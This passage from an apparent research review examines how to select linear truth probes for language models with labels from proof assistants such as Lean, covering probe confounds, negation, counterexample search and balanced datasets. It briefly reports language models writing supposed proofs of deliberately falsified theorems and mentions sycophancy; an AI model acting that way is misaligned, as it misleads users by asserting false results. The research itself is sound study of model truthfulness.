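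Part of the probe's success also had nothing to do with logic. When Villuri and colleagues removed the premises, which made it impossible to tell from the text whether the conclusion followed, a probe still reached an AUC of 0.817, because invalid conclusions often sounded less plausible by themselves. This was much less true of edits that swapped the roles of two things in a sentence while keeping the same words. For those edits, the AUC was 0.592 without the premises and 0.915 with them, which is better evidence that the model had checked the argument.

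The figures for the 4-billion model also give a rough estimate of how many labels it would take to show that a probe is better than the model's own answers. The model was wrong on 82 items, and the probe got 52 of these right. The two overall accuracies (95.0% for the probe) imply that the probe was wrong on about 30 items that the model got right. They therefore disagreed on about 82 items (52 + 30), and the probe was right on 63% of those. By the formula from the previous section, choosing between them with a 1% risk of failure would take about 130 disagreements, or about 1,900 labelled statements at this rate of disagreement.

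In *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that probes for correctness actually detect how much probability the model gives to an answer, added up over all the ways of writing it, rather than whether the answer is correct. They trained probes on two sets of correctly labelled pairs of right and wrong answers. In the first set the model gave more probability to the right answer, and in the second it gave more to the wrong one. They tested both kinds of probe on the same new questions, against a baseline that picks the answer whose words have the highest average log-probability. Across four models and three datasets, probes trained on the first set beat the baseline in all twelve cases, and probes trained on the second did worse than the baseline in all twelve.

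Another experiment used probes trained only on pairs of wrong answers, labelled by which one the model assigned the higher probability. For Qwen2.5-7B, these probes picked the right answer to 78% of the school science questions in the ARC-Challenge dataset, compared with 50% for the baseline.

These experiments mostly used multiple-choice questions about science, social bias and safety, so their results may not carry over to mathematical statements. They also seem to conflict with the results on sums, where probes found the correct digit even when the model was about to output a wrong one. The training data may explain the difference. Yu and colleagues trained the probe on pairs where the model's preference was either always right or always wrong, so the probe could use that preference, or its reverse, as a substitute for truth. In the sums, the model was correct about half the time, and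 its answer was a poor guide to the label.

Selection with proof-assistant labels should therefore include "what the model would answer" as a candidate, alongside "what a human would say". The labelled statements must then include enough that the model answers incorrectly. A proof assistant can easily supply these, because its verdict does not depend on the model's answer.

### Probes that detect something else

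In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained probes to recognise whether a question called for deduction, induction or abduction (finding the best explanation). The 250 questions of each type came from a different existing dataset. At layer 32 of Qwen3-14B, the probes were 100% accurate. The team then removed from the activations everything that a linear regression could predict from the source dataset, the number of answer options and the length of the model's response. Accuracy fell to 33.5%, compared with 33.3% for guessing.

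The experiment cannot establish Sahoo and colleagues' conclusion that the probes had detected only format. Every type came from exactly one dataset, so removing the source also removed the type, and accuracy had to fall to about chance whatever the probes had detected. The weaker conclusion, that nobody can tell from such data what a probe has learned, does hold. Marks and Tegmark's comparisons avoid this problem because their true and false statements share the same template. A collection that took its true statements from a library of theorems and its false ones from somewhere else would have the same problem as Sahoo and colleagues' data.

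*Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) tested probes on solutions that Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters wrote for hard mathematics problems, so its results bear only indirectly on stated claims. A probe predicted whether the final answer was correct with an AUC of 0.81. A classifier that used only eleven features of the text, such as how often the model backtracked, reached 0.78 for the smaller model and 0.77 for the larger. No single probe located the step that ruined a solution better than a rule based on the solution's length. In the larger model, two probes trained in different ways on the same activations ranked two kinds of failure in opposite orders. Tests of truth probes on mathematics should therefore include a classifier trained on the text alone, since a probe that barely beats it may be detecting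 little more than wording.

### From sums to theorems

A model can add two three-digit numbers while processing the sum, because the addition takes only a few steps. But its activations at the end of a statement come from a fixed number of layers, however hard the statement is, so it cannot work through a fifty-page proof in one pass over the sentence. If a theorem has no shorter known proof, the activations can reflect its truth only if the result was in the model's training data or the model has a shortcut or rough heuristic for judging it.

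The maze results in the table show that a signal can fade quickly as the number of steps grows. In this task, the model judges a claim about where an ant ends up after a series of moves on a grid. Villuri and colleagues took each false position from the true end of another path, so the claim alone did not reveal whether it was true. The probe reached an AUC of 0.704 with two or three moves, but only 0.581, close to chance, with four to six. The model was very small. A version with 1.7 billion parameters reached 0.799 on the maze task from its output scores alone, so larger models can presumably follow longer paths, but a long proof involves far more than six steps.

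A model can recall a known theorem without proving it, and Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, offer one explanation of how recall could lead to a truth signal. They trained a one-layer model on artificial text in which true statements tended to appear near other true ones and false statements near false ones. The model first memorized individual facts. Later it learned to separate true from false along a line, because whether the preceding text was true or false helped predict what came next. They report a similar pattern in pretrained language models.

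If truth signals arise mainly in this way, they depend on facts the model has memorized. The signal may be strong for a famous theorem, but mathematicians are also right about it, so the theorem cannot help separate truth from human opinion. For an obscure or new theorem, the model has nothing to recall. The statements most likely to be useful are those that a model can judge correctly in one reading but that people often get wrong. False claims that a number is prime, like the one about 91, may qualify, but only a test would show whether a given model's activations reflect their falsehood.

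A model that writes out its reasoning before answering can do much more computation. With up to 2,048 tokens of reasoning, Qwen3-0.6B's accuracy on the deductions rose from 50% to 90%. One could place a probe at the end of the reasoning, but the model may by then have stated its conclusion in words, and the probe might just be detecting that statement.

It is also unclear whether a probe chosen on sums would work on theorems, even if the model represented the truth of both. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that some truth directions are general while others are specific to one domain. Probes trained on factual truth failed to detect sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), and vice versa. Training on all the domains together still produced a general direction. By analogy, labelled statements from many areas of mathematics, including some with longer proofs,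 should give a better chance of selecting a general probe than arithmetic alone.

### The nearest studies with Lean

No published study appears to have selected truth probes with proof-assistant labels or trained them on labels from Lean, Rocq or Isabelle. The absence of training studies is more certain for Lean than for the other two, where a study could more easily have been missed.

Two studies come close to testing for such a signal. *Geometric Measurements of the Axiom of Choice in Neural Proof Embeddings* (2026) describes linear probes on the activations of a neural network trained on the text of Lean theorem statements. The probes predict a measure of length and which of 24 areas of Mathlib a theorem belongs to. For *LeanProgress* (2025), researchers fine-tuned DeepSeek Coder 1.3B, a language model for programming, to estimate how many steps remain in an unfinished Lean proof. Its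 training examples came from successful proofs, and the theorems in Mathlib have all passed Lean's checks. Data like these contain no false statements, so they can't be used on their own to train a truth probe, which requires both true and false examples.

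## How do proofs and disproofs differ as sources of labels?

A proof assistant can supply both "true" and "false" labels, and its kernel checks both in the same way. Which label is easier to obtain depends mostly on the logical form of the claim and partly on the material provers learn from.

### A disproof is a proof of the negation

Lean has no separate mechanism for refuting statements. It defines "not P", written `¬ P`, as `P → False`, where `False` is a proposition that has no proof. A proof of `¬ P` is therefore a function that would turn any evidence for P into evidence for something impossible. This theorem disproves the claim that $n^2 + n + 41$ is prime for every natural number:

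```lean
theorem not_always_prime :
    ¬ ∀ n : Nat, Nat.Prime (n ^ 2 + n + 41) := by
  intro h
  exact absurd (h 40) (by norm_num)
```

The step `intro h` assumes the claim and names it `h`. Applying `h` to 40 would imply that 1,681 is prime. The tactic `norm_num`, which does calculations, proves that it isn't, and `absurd` combines the two statements into a contradiction. The kernel then checks the finished term against the statement, as it does for any other theorem, so the label "false" is as trustworthy as the label "true".

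*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) reports that every proof and disproof from AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's prover for Lean, goes through the same final check. Lean's standard command-line program verifies the complete file, and another command confirms that the proof depends only on Lean's three usual axioms.

The check on axioms matters because AlphaProof starts a disproof with a private axiom, `(α → False) → α`, which lets the search replace a goal α by its negation. If this axiom were kept as a permanent assumption, it could be used to prove any statement. When α is `False`, the part in brackets is trivially true, so the axiom proves `False`, from which anything follows. A proof that still relied on this axiom would fail the final check.

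### Universal and existential claims

Many theorems have the form "for all x, if H then C", where H is a hypothesis about x and C is the conclusion. The negation takes two steps:

$$\neg\,\forall x\,\big(H(x) \to C(x)\big) \iff \exists x\,\neg\big(H(x) \to C(x)\big) \iff \exists x\,\big(H(x) \wedge \neg C(x)\big)$$

"If H then C" is false only when H is true and C is false. The negation of "for all x, if H then C" is therefore "for some x, H is true and C is false", and such an x is a counterexample.

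An easy mistake when negating a statement is to keep its hypotheses and negate only the conclusion. The negation of "every prime number is odd" is "some prime number is not odd", which is true because of 2. Negating only the conclusion gives "every prime number is not odd", which is false, so a prover could never refute the original claim by proving it. If no x satisfies H, both "if H then C" and "if H then not C" hold for every x, and the same statement could be labeled both true and false. AlphaProof avoids these problems by moving all hypotheses back into the statement before negating it.

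The quantifiers, "for all" and "there is", largely determine how much work each label takes:

| Claim | What a proof needs | What a disproof needs |
|---|---|---|
| Every x has property P. | an argument that covers all x | one x without P |
| Some x has property P. | one x with P | an argument that covers all x |
| For every x there is a y related to it. | a way to find a y for any x | one x, and an argument that no y works for it |

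Euler's 18th-century conjecture about sums of powers implied that no fifth power is the sum of four positive fifth powers. In 1966 Leon Lander and Thomas Parkin found a counterexample by computer: $27^5 + 84^5 + 110^5 + 133^5 = 144^5$. Proving Euler's claim would have required an argument about infinitely many numbers, but anyone can check the counterexample by working out five powers and adding four of them. The same equation proves the opposite claim, that some fifth power is such a sum.

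A counterexample is not always this easy to check. One of the statements in the earlier comparison of two probes was "Every continuous function on the real line has a derivative at some point." Disproving it requires naming a continuous function and showing that it has no derivative at any point, which again takes a general argument. Some claims are hard both to prove and to disprove. The twin prime conjecture states that for every number n there is a larger prime p such that p + 2 is also prime. Listing such pairs does not prove it, and disproving it would require a number n and an argument that no such pair lies beyond n.

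Not every disproof includes a counterexample. In 1919 George Pólya conjectured that, for any limit above 1, at least half of the whole numbers from 1 up to that limit have an odd number of prime factors, counting repeated ones. (The number 1 has zero prime factors, which is an even number.) Brian Haselgrove proved in 1958 that this fails for some limit, without identifying one. The smallest such limit is 906,150,257. Haselgrove's proof was enough to label the conjecture false.

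### Negation in Rocq

Rocq also defines "not P" as a function from P to `False`, and its kernel checks disproofs like any other proofs. But its basic logic is constructive, so it lacks the law of excluded middle, by which either P or "not P" must hold. If a prover derives a contradiction from "not P", P follows in Lean with Mathlib and in Isabelle's higher-order logic, which both have this law. In Rocq's basic logic, the contradiction only proves "not not P", which is enough to label "not P" false but doesn't prove P.

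In Rocq, both steps in negating "for all x, if H then C" also work in only one direction, from right to left in the formula above. A counterexample still refutes "every x has P", but refuting "every x has P" does not by itself produce an x without P, because a constructive proof that something exists has to contain an example. Similarly, refuting "if H then C" proves "not C", but only "not not H" rather than H. An argument like Haselgrove's may therefore prove the negation of a universal claim without proving the corresponding "there is" statement.

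The consequences for labelling are small. Every proof or disproof in Rocq's basic logic is also valid in the classical logic that most mathematicians use, so the labels don't change, though there may be fewer of them unless the user adds excluded middle as an axiom. No labels are lost for claims that a program can decide, such as "91 is a prime number", because Rocq can prove "P or not P" for these without the axiom. The main risk is that some constructive mathematicians use axioms that contradict excluded middle, which could allow a disproof of a statement that is true in ordinary mathematics.

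### Where disproofs are scarce

Disproofs are scarce, even though a single counterexample is enough to refute a universal claim, because mathematicians mainly publish what is true. Textbooks state theorems and leave out most of the false conjectures that came before them. Mathlib does the same, apart from a small separate folder of formalized counterexamples. Some of its theorems contain a negation, and many prove that something exists, so the training data for provers trained on it does include the techniques that a disproof requires. But it includes few plausible false claims together with their refutations.

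In *Learning to Disprove*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) blame this shortage for existing provers' poor performance on counterexample problems. Some developers already have their provers attempt a disproof when a proof attempt fails, but these disproof attempts are a minority of the training data.

### Programs that look for counterexamples

Proof assistants had tools for finding counterexamples long before language models could write proofs. People normally use these tools to avoid wasting hours trying to prove a false lemma.

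Isabelle has two tools that search for counterexamples, Quickcheck and Nitpick. Quickcheck substitutes random or systematically chosen values for the variables and computes whether the claim holds. It would refute the claim that $n^2 + n + 41$ is prime for every natural number $n$ as soon as it tried 40. Quickcheck works only where Isabelle can run the definitions as a program, so it cannot test a claim about all continuous functions. Nitpick, which Jasmin Blanchette and Tobias Nipkow presented in 2010, instead looks for a small finite model in which the hypotheses hold and the conclusion fails. It limits each type to a few elements and translates the problem into a large formula of true-or-false variables for a separate solver. For example, the claim that every commutative operation is associative fails on the two elements 0 and 1 if the operation gives 0 for the pair (1, 1) and 1 for every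 other pair. Then (0 ∘ 0) ∘ 1 is 0, while 0 ∘ (0 ∘ 1) is 1.

Lean's Plausible works much like QuickCheck. It generates random examples, and if one breaks the claim, it tries to simplify that example before showing it to the user. If none does, Plausible closes the goal with the placeholder `sorry`. Someone who forgot to check the axioms could mistake the result for a proof.

These tools work outside the kernel, so a counterexample they suggest must be turned into a checked disproof before it can supply a label. For a numerical example, this may take only a line or two. Nitpick sometimes warns that a counterexample may be spurious, for example because it had to approximate an infinite type by a finite one. The tools are best at finding small counterexamples. Random tests with numbers below 100 would never refute Euler's claim about fifth powers, and testing Pólya's conjecture one limit at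 a time would take over 900 million steps.

Language models can suggest counterexamples that a blind search would not find, such as a particular function known from analysis. They can also write the Lean proof that the counterexample works.

### Training language models to disprove

Li and colleagues produced training problems by removing hypotheses from theorems that already had proofs. Every hypothesis in a well-chosen theorem should be necessary, so removing one will often make the statement false. They obtained 575,039 candidate problems from 321,929 theorems. The task in each problem is to find an object that satisfies the remaining hypotheses but not the conclusion.

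One example is about sequences of integers with

$$x(n) = x(n-1) - x(n-2) + x(n-3) - x(n-4) \quad \text{for } n \ge 5.$$

The original theorem also assumes that $x(10) = -267$, $x(11) = 211$, $x(12) = 375$ and $x(13) \ne 420$, and concludes that $x(14) \ne 523$. It holds because the rule gives $x(14) = x(13) + 103$. Without the hypothesis $x(13) \ne 420$, the conclusion can fail. A counterexample must have $x(13) = 420$ and $x(14) = 523$, and the whole sequence must obey the rule. Li and colleagues give such a sequence, which repeats every ten terms.

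Some of the 575,039 candidates are true, because removing a hypothesis that a theorem doesn't need leaves the theorem true. A candidate therefore gets the label "false" only once Lean has accepted a disproof.

A model that almost never finds a valid counterexample learns little from its attempts, so Li and colleagues also rewarded the model for an easier task, finding an example that violates the removed hypothesis. This is a sensible intermediate goal because the original theorem is true, so any counterexample to the weakened statement must violate that hypothesis. In the sequence problem, the easier target is $x(13) = 420$.

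Qwen3 8B, from Alibaba, and DeepSeek-Prover-V2 7B were trained together. Qwen3 proposed counterexamples in ordinary mathematical language, and DeepSeek-Prover wrote the Lean proofs. On about 3,000 candidates held back from training, the pair found and proved a counterexample for 54% within nine attempts, compared with about 47% without the additional reward. If these candidates are typical, more than 300,000 of the 575,039 are false. The other 46% include both true statements and false ones that the models failed to disprove.

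These figures are uncertain because an earlier draft of the paper misstated the target of the sequence problem. It printed $x(14) \ne 523$, which repeats the conclusion instead of negating it. The draft counted as correct a model response that gave a sequence with $x(14) = 0$. That sequence meets the printed target, but it also satisfies the conclusion, so it is not a counterexample. Li and colleagues corrected the example in their revision but did not report rerunning the experiments. The estimate of 300,000 false statements depends on whether the experiments used correct negations. The kernel would not catch this mistake, since it would accept a valid proof of the wrong target.

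The harder test used problems from four well-known textbooks of counterexamples. A 7-billion-parameter translation model put these into Lean, giving 1,058 formal statements. The table shows how many of them several systems solved:

| System | 1 attempt | 4 attempts | 9 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 19 | 65 | 103 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 61 | 135 | 158 |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 | 89 | 177 | 215 |
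| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | 127 | 200 | 224 |
| Li and colleagues' pair | 222 | 274 | 302 |

The trained pair solved as many problems in one attempt as the best existing prover did in nine, give or take two. But the 302 solved problems are 29% of the collection. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark contains errors, so they report counts instead of percentages. Some of the 756 unsolved problems may have no solution as formalized, so the success rate on the solvable problems could be considerably higher.

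Most of the improvement came from better proof writing. When Li and colleagues replaced only the untrained proposer with the trained one, the success rate after nine attempts rose from 21.0% to 21.5%. Replacing only the proof writer raised it to 27.7%. This could mean that finding a counterexample is less of an obstacle than proving in Lean that it works. But their case studies also show the proposer failing at simple calculations and the proof writer not using the example it received. The small gain from training the proposer may therefore be partly due to the proof writer making poor use of the proposer's suggestions.

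The five existing provers that Li and colleagues examined gained almost nothing from more than about ten attempts. More computing time with the same models would therefore probably not label many more false statements, but better models might. Li and colleagues expect larger models to remove some of the weaknesses. Their own two models have only 7 and 8 billion parameters, and the general-purpose models they compared were mostly small, cheap versions from 2025, so the result is a poor guide to what the strongest systems of 2026 could disprove.

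### Disproof in AlphaProof's training

AlphaProof learned to disprove on a much larger scale. Its main training phase used about 80 million formal statements, which a language model had translated from roughly one million problems in ordinary language. Nobody knew in advance which statements were true. Some were false because of translation errors, but they were still useful for practice.

For every attempt, a program picked a statement and decided at random whether AlphaProof should prove or disprove it. Hubert and colleagues list the settings in a supplement. The disprove rate was 50%, so half of the attempts aimed at the negation. How often a statement came up depended on what had happened to it before:

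| Status of the statement | Sampling weight |
|---|---|
| New, tried only a few times, or solved in some attempts but not others | 1 |
| Undecided: still unsolved after eight attempts | 0.1 |
| Fully proved: twelve successful proofs in a row | 0.001 |
| Disproved | 0 |

AlphaProof thus retried an undecided statement a tenth as often as it tried a new one, kept retrying a proved statement until it could prove it reliably, and never retried a statement it had disproved. These weights determine what the system practises on. They don't reflect how certain a result is, since one checked proof settles a statement as conclusively as a disproof does. Both proofs and disproofs went into the training data, but failed attempts did not.

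This schedule suits training better than labelling. With the direction chosen at random, about one statement in 256 would go through its first eight attempts without any attempt at disproof, provided none of the eight succeeded. The selection procedure described earlier avoids this by searching for a proof and a disproof separately. Statements also received unequal amounts of computation, because AlphaProof started with 250 search steps and allowed 17% more for each recent failure, up to 16,000.

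Anyone planning to collect labels this way would want to know how many of the 80 million statements were proved, disproved or left undecided. Hubert and colleagues plot the three shares over training but give no final percentages. They write only that the share of proved or disproved statements rose steadily and left "only a fraction" undecided. Even exact percentages would describe the formal statements, not the original problems, since one problem could have many translations, some of them wrong.

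AlphaProof's results at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad include figures for disproof. Some problems ask for an answer as well as a proof, so the team had a language model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, generate 500 candidate answers for each of them. AlphaProof then had ten minutes to refute each candidate. It eliminated 99% of the wrong answers to Problem 1 and 98% of those to Problem 2, but only 7% of those to Problem 6.

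The logical form of the candidates probably explains much of this gap. Problem 1 asks for all real numbers α such that $\lfloor\alpha\rfloor + \lfloor 2\alpha\rfloor + \dots + \lfloor n\alpha\rfloor$ is a multiple of $n$ for every positive integer $n$ (the brackets mean rounding down). The values α = 1 and n = 2 refute the candidate answer "all integers", because 1 + 2 = 3 is odd. Problem 6 concerns a family of functions on the rational numbers and asks for the smallest $c$ such that, for every function $f$ in the family, $f(r) + f(-r)$ takes at most $c$ different values. The correct answer is 2. To refute the answer "3", AlphaProof would have to prove that no function in the family gives more than two values, which requires a general argument and is a large part of solving the problem.

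### Uneven labels

When a prover finds proofs more easily than disproofs, or the reverse, the statements it labels are not a fair sample. An invented example shows how this can lead someone to choose the wrong probe. Suppose a collection contains 1,000 claims beginning with "every" and 1,000 beginning with "some", and half of each are true. The prover proves 20% of the true "every" claims and disproves 80% of the false ones. For the "some" claims, it proves 80% of the true ones and disproves 20% of the false ones.

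The labelled "every" claims are then 100 true and 400 false, and the labelled "some" claims are 400 true and 100 false. A probe that detects only the first word, and outputs "false" for "every" and "true" for "some", would get 800 of the 1,000 labelled statements right but only half of the full collection. One remedy is to keep equal numbers of true and false statements within each form. In this example, that leaves 400 labelled statements, on which the probe scores 50%. Another option is to reword some of the claims, since "every n has P" and "no n lacks P" mean the same and deserve the same label.

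The same care is needed within a disagreement set. If nearly all the labels in the set are "false", the probe that outputs "false" more often will score higher, even if it is only biased towards that label. Tempting generalizations such as the one about $n^2 + n + 41$ produce this kind of set, because people tend to believe them and a counterexample refutes them. Surprising truths such as 0.999… = 1 would reveal the bias, but the prover has to find proofs to label them.

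## Where can false statements come from without giving the probe a shortcut?

A proof of any theorem P is also a disproof of "not P", so every theorem supplies one false statement without a new proof. Someone with 10,000 theorems could negate each one and have 20,000 labeled statements. But all the false statements would contain an added negation, while most of the true ones would contain none. A probe trained on them could score nearly 100% by detecting the word "not". Using these statements to choose among candidate probes has the same weakness, because a probe that detects "not" would beat one that detects truth.

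### What negation does to a probe

Levinstein and Herrmann trained probes on LLaMA 30B with affirmative statements about animals, cities, inventions and similar subjects, then tested them on negated statements about science and companies. About half of the test statements were true, and five of the six probes did worse than chance. They then trained new probes on the affirmative version of every test statement, plus 550 negated statements about companies. The new probes still did poorly on the negated science statements.

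Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, traced such failures to two separate directions in the activations. They approximate the activations $a$ of a statement by

$$a \approx m + \tau\, t_G + \tau p\, t_P$$

Here $m$ is the average for statements with the same topic and polarity (affirmed or negated). $\tau$ is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and $p$ is 1 for affirmed statements and −1 for negated ones. The general truth direction $t_G$ points from false to true in both polarities. The polarity-sensitive direction $t_P$ points from false to true for affirmed statements and the opposite way for negated ones. On Llama-3-8B, $t_G$ had an AUC near 1 for both kinds of statement, while the AUC of $t_P$ was near 1 for affirmed statements and near 0 for negated ones.

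The formula shows when a probe trained only on affirmed statements will fail. Among these, true and false activations differ on average by $2(t_G + t_P)$, so subtracting the averages gives a probe with the direction $w = t_G + t_P$. Among negated statements the difference is $2(t_G - t_P)$, and the probe's average score for true statements exceeds that for false ones by

$$w \cdot 2(t_G - t_P) = 2\left(|t_G|^2 - |t_P|^2\right)$$

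If $t_G$ is longer than $t_P$, the probe also works on negated statements. If $t_P$ is longer, the probe gives reversed answers on them. This fits what Poulis and colleagues measured on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. At layer 7, where probes gave reversed answers, $t_P$ explained about 38% of the truth-related variance in the activations and $t_G$ about 10%. At layer 12, each explained about 33%, and in the middle layers $t_G$ explained more than $t_P$.

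Model size matters too. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, trained probes on affirmed statements about six topics and tested them on the statements' negations. The probes generalized on none of the six topics for Llama-2-7B, four for Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, five for Llama-3.1-70B and all six for the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-70B. Bao and colleagues conclude that the inconsistency comes from the weaker models, not the probes. However, they counted any AUC above 0.5 as generalization and probed only one layer of each model. For Llama-3.1-8B they used layer 12, where Poulis and colleagues found the two directions about equally strong in the instruction-tuned version, so probes on a later layer might have generalized better.

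Training on equal numbers of affirmed and negated statements, with half of each true, makes $t_P$ cancel out. A collection of affirmed theorems and their negations does not have this balance. Subtracting its averages gives

$$(m_{\text{aff}} + t_G + t_P) - (m_{\text{neg}} - t_G + t_P) = 2t_G + (m_{\text{aff}} - m_{\text{neg}})$$

Here $t_P$ also cancels, but the general difference between affirmed and negated sentences remains. If that difference is large compared with $t_G$, the probe mainly detects negation.

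### Four sources of false statements

Negating theorems is only one way to get false statements. The table compares four sources by what else changes along with the truth.

| Source | True statement | False statement | What else changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negated theorem | Every prime greater than 2 is odd. | Not every prime greater than 2 is odd. | A negation appears. |
| Hypothesis removed | Every prime greater than 2 is odd. | Every prime is odd. | The statement gets shorter and more general. |
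| Altered theorem | Every prime greater than 2 is odd. | Every odd number greater than 2 is prime. | The wording and often the author change. |
| Wrong answer | The only even prime is 2. | The only even prime is 4. | Only the answer changes. |

Negated theorems become more useful if some of the original theorems are negative. "The square root of 2 is not rational" is true, and removing "not" makes it false. Adding enough such theorems gives both affirmative and negative statements among the true ones and among the false ones. It also helps to express some negations without the word "not", for example "91 is composite" instead of "91 is not prime".

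Removing a hypothesis leaves no such marker, but it shortens the statement. If all the false statements were made this way, a probe could do well by measuring length, so the collection also needs true statements that have lost a hypothesis. The counterexample training data from the previous section include some, which could be used once proved.

### Theorems altered to be false

A language model can produce more varied false statements by altering theorems. For *BrokenMath*, Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev (2025) started with more than 600 problems from 2025 mathematics competitions. They gave GPT-5-mini each problem with its solution and asked for a plausible but provably false version. An International Mathematical Olympiad medalist then checked and reworded the results, discarding those that were meaningless or too easy to recognize as false, which left 504 problems.

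Three of their examples show how much else an alteration can change:

- A problem about a hexagon asked for the difference between its greatest and least possible areas. The altered version asks for a proof that the difference is 40, which is wrong.
- A problem from the USA Mathematical Olympiad asked for a proof that a certain polynomial has a nonreal root. The altered version says "no nonreal root".
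- A third problem asked for all functions that satisfy an equation. The altered version asks for a proof that a nonzero one exists, when none does.

The second alteration adds a negation. The other two replace a question with a claim, and the original question has no truth value until someone rewrites it as a statement. The competition organizers wrote the originals, while a language model and an expert wrote the false versions, so a probe might also detect the difference in style. One remedy is to have the same model and expert rewrite the true statements without changing their meaning.

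Language models often accept altered theorems, so these statements could help separate a probe for truth from a probe for what the model would answer. When Petrov and colleagues asked for proofs of the false statements, GPT-5 supplied a supposed proof for 29% of them and DeepSeek-V3.1 for 70%. But a model may write a false proof because the user asked for one. Telling DeepSeek-V3.1 to check the problem first lowered its rate by 34 percentage points. Asking whether a statement is true is therefore a better way to find out what a model would answer than asking for a proof.

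*Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), which describes the evaluation platform MathArena, applies the same idea to research mathematics. Its BrokenArXiv test consists of 87 claims taken from the abstracts of recent papers and altered to be false. Some reverse an implication, and others restate a conjecture that the source paper disproves. A model passes if it recognizes that the claim is false or says that it cannot prove the claim. The pass rates were 71.7% for GPT-5.5, 37.7% for GPT-5.4 and 4.5% for Claude Opus 4.6.

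The labels in these two collections come from people and language models, not from a proof assistant. The BrokenArXiv labels also depend on the original claim being correct, and a new paper can contain mistakes. A Lean disproof would remove this uncertainty, but may be hard to get. In a separate MathArena test, the best models proved only 17.1% of 41 research-level statements in Lean, so competition problems are probably a better place to start.

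### Wrong answers

A problem with exactly one correct answer supplies false statements that differ from the true one only in the answer. Consider these two claims:

- The positive whole number $n$ with $n^2 + n = 56$ is 7.
- The positive whole number $n$ with $n^2 + n = 56$ is 9.

To label both, one proves that 7 is a solution and that every solution equals 7. The second part refutes 9 and every other wrong answer. The argument is the same for any problem, so in Lean we can write it for an arbitrary property `P` of natural numbers:

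```lean
example (P : Nat → Prop) (only7 : ∀ n, P n → n = 7) : ¬ P 9 := by
  intro h
  have h97 : 9 = 7 := only7 9 h
  omega
```

`P n` means that `n` is a solution. The hypothesis `only7` states that every solution equals 7. The proof assumes that 9 is a solution and applies `only7` to get `9 = 7`, from which `omega` derives a contradiction. Some questions don't need a separate proof of uniqueness. The remainder when $3^{100}$ is divided by 7, for example, can only have one value, so proving that it is 4 rules out every other value.

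In *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) translate each problem into a formal statement once, leave a slot for the answer and fill it with several values suggested by a language model. The resulting statements have a suitable form, but the researchers want to find and prove the correct answer, so they don't try to refute the rest. Labelling the wrong answers as false would still require disproofs, for example from a proof that the correct answer is unique.

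Requiring a proof that the answer is unique also catches some bad translations. In one of Lin and colleagues' examples, some children share 12 candies and each gets 4, so there are 3 children. The formal statement left out the 4 and required only a number that divides 12, which made both 3 and 6 provable. Neither answer would get a label, because nobody could prove that 3 is the only one. Lin and colleagues searched for problems with two provable answers and flagged at least 6.1% of the formal statements from open-weight translation models and 1.8% of those from GPT-5.6 Sol.

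A probe can still use the size of the numbers as a shortcut if the correct answers are mostly small and the wrong ones are random numbers up to a million. We can prevent this by swapping answers between similar problems. The positive solution is 9 for $n^2 + n = 90$ and 7 for $n^2 + n = 56$, so we can use each number as the wrong answer to the other equation. Each equation and each number then appears once in a true statement and once in a false one. Wrong answers could also come from a language model's own failed attempts, which would make them more plausible and help reveal a probe that only detects what the model would answer.

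### A balanced design

Adding "not" to both claims about $n^2 + n = 56$ gives all four combinations of truth and polarity:

| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| Affirmed | The positive solution is 7. | The positive solution is 9. |
| Negated | The positive solution is not 9. | The positive solution is not 7. |

We can label all four statements from the proof that 7 is the only positive solution. Doing the same for $n^2 + n = 90$ brings the total to eight statements, and 7 and 9 each appear once in each of the four groups.

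Now suppose we have many such sets and three candidate probes. One tracks truth with 90% accuracy in every group. Another outputs "true" whenever the statement contains no "not". The third outputs "true" whenever the number solves the equation, whether or not the sentence contains "not", much like the probes that may have detected the association between "Paris" and "France". Their accuracies would be as follows (the 90% is invented and the rest follows from the definitions):

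| The probe detects | Affirmed, true | Affirmed, false | Negated, true | Negated, false | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| truth | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| no "not" | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| a matching number | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 50% |

A collection of affirmed theorems and their negations contains only affirmed true statements and negated false ones, so the probe that detects "not" scores 100% and the truth probe 90%. In a collection without negations, the probe that detects a matching number scores 100% and the truth probe 90%. When the collection has equal numbers of affirmed true, affirmed false, negated true and negated false statements, the truth probe scores 90% and the other two score 50%.

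The full design needs only about 30 statements, if they are sufficiently independent. The truth probe disagrees with each of the other two probes on half of the statements and is right in 90% of these disagreements. By the formula given earlier, 15 disagreements are enough to choose between two such probes with a 1% risk of failure.

Most real probes will be mixtures, so average scores are worth comparing as well as accuracies. For example, a probe's average scores might be 0.9 for affirmed true statements, 0.3 for affirmed false ones, 0.6 for negated true ones and 0.2 for negated false ones. On average, true statements then score 0.5 higher than false ones (0.75 against 0.25), and affirmed statements score 0.2 higher than negated ones (0.6 against 0.4). This probe mainly tracks truth but is biased towards classifying affirmed statements as true. Bürger and colleagues found that affirmed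 and negated statements need slightly different cut-offs even along $t_G$, and built a correction into their classifier.

### Length, topic and familiarity

The balanced design also controls for length. "Not" makes a statement longer, but it appears equally often in true and false ones. The answers should have the same number of digits, since longer numbers may take more tokens. For the other sources, one can match true and false statements by length, then use a text-only classifier to look for remaining differences.

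Another check is to train the same kind of probe on a model with random weights. Such a model has learned no facts, so a high score would mean that the probe can predict the labels from the wording alone. When Bao and colleagues did this with Llama-3.1-8B and statements about animals, the AUC fell from 1.0 to between 0.50 and 0.58.

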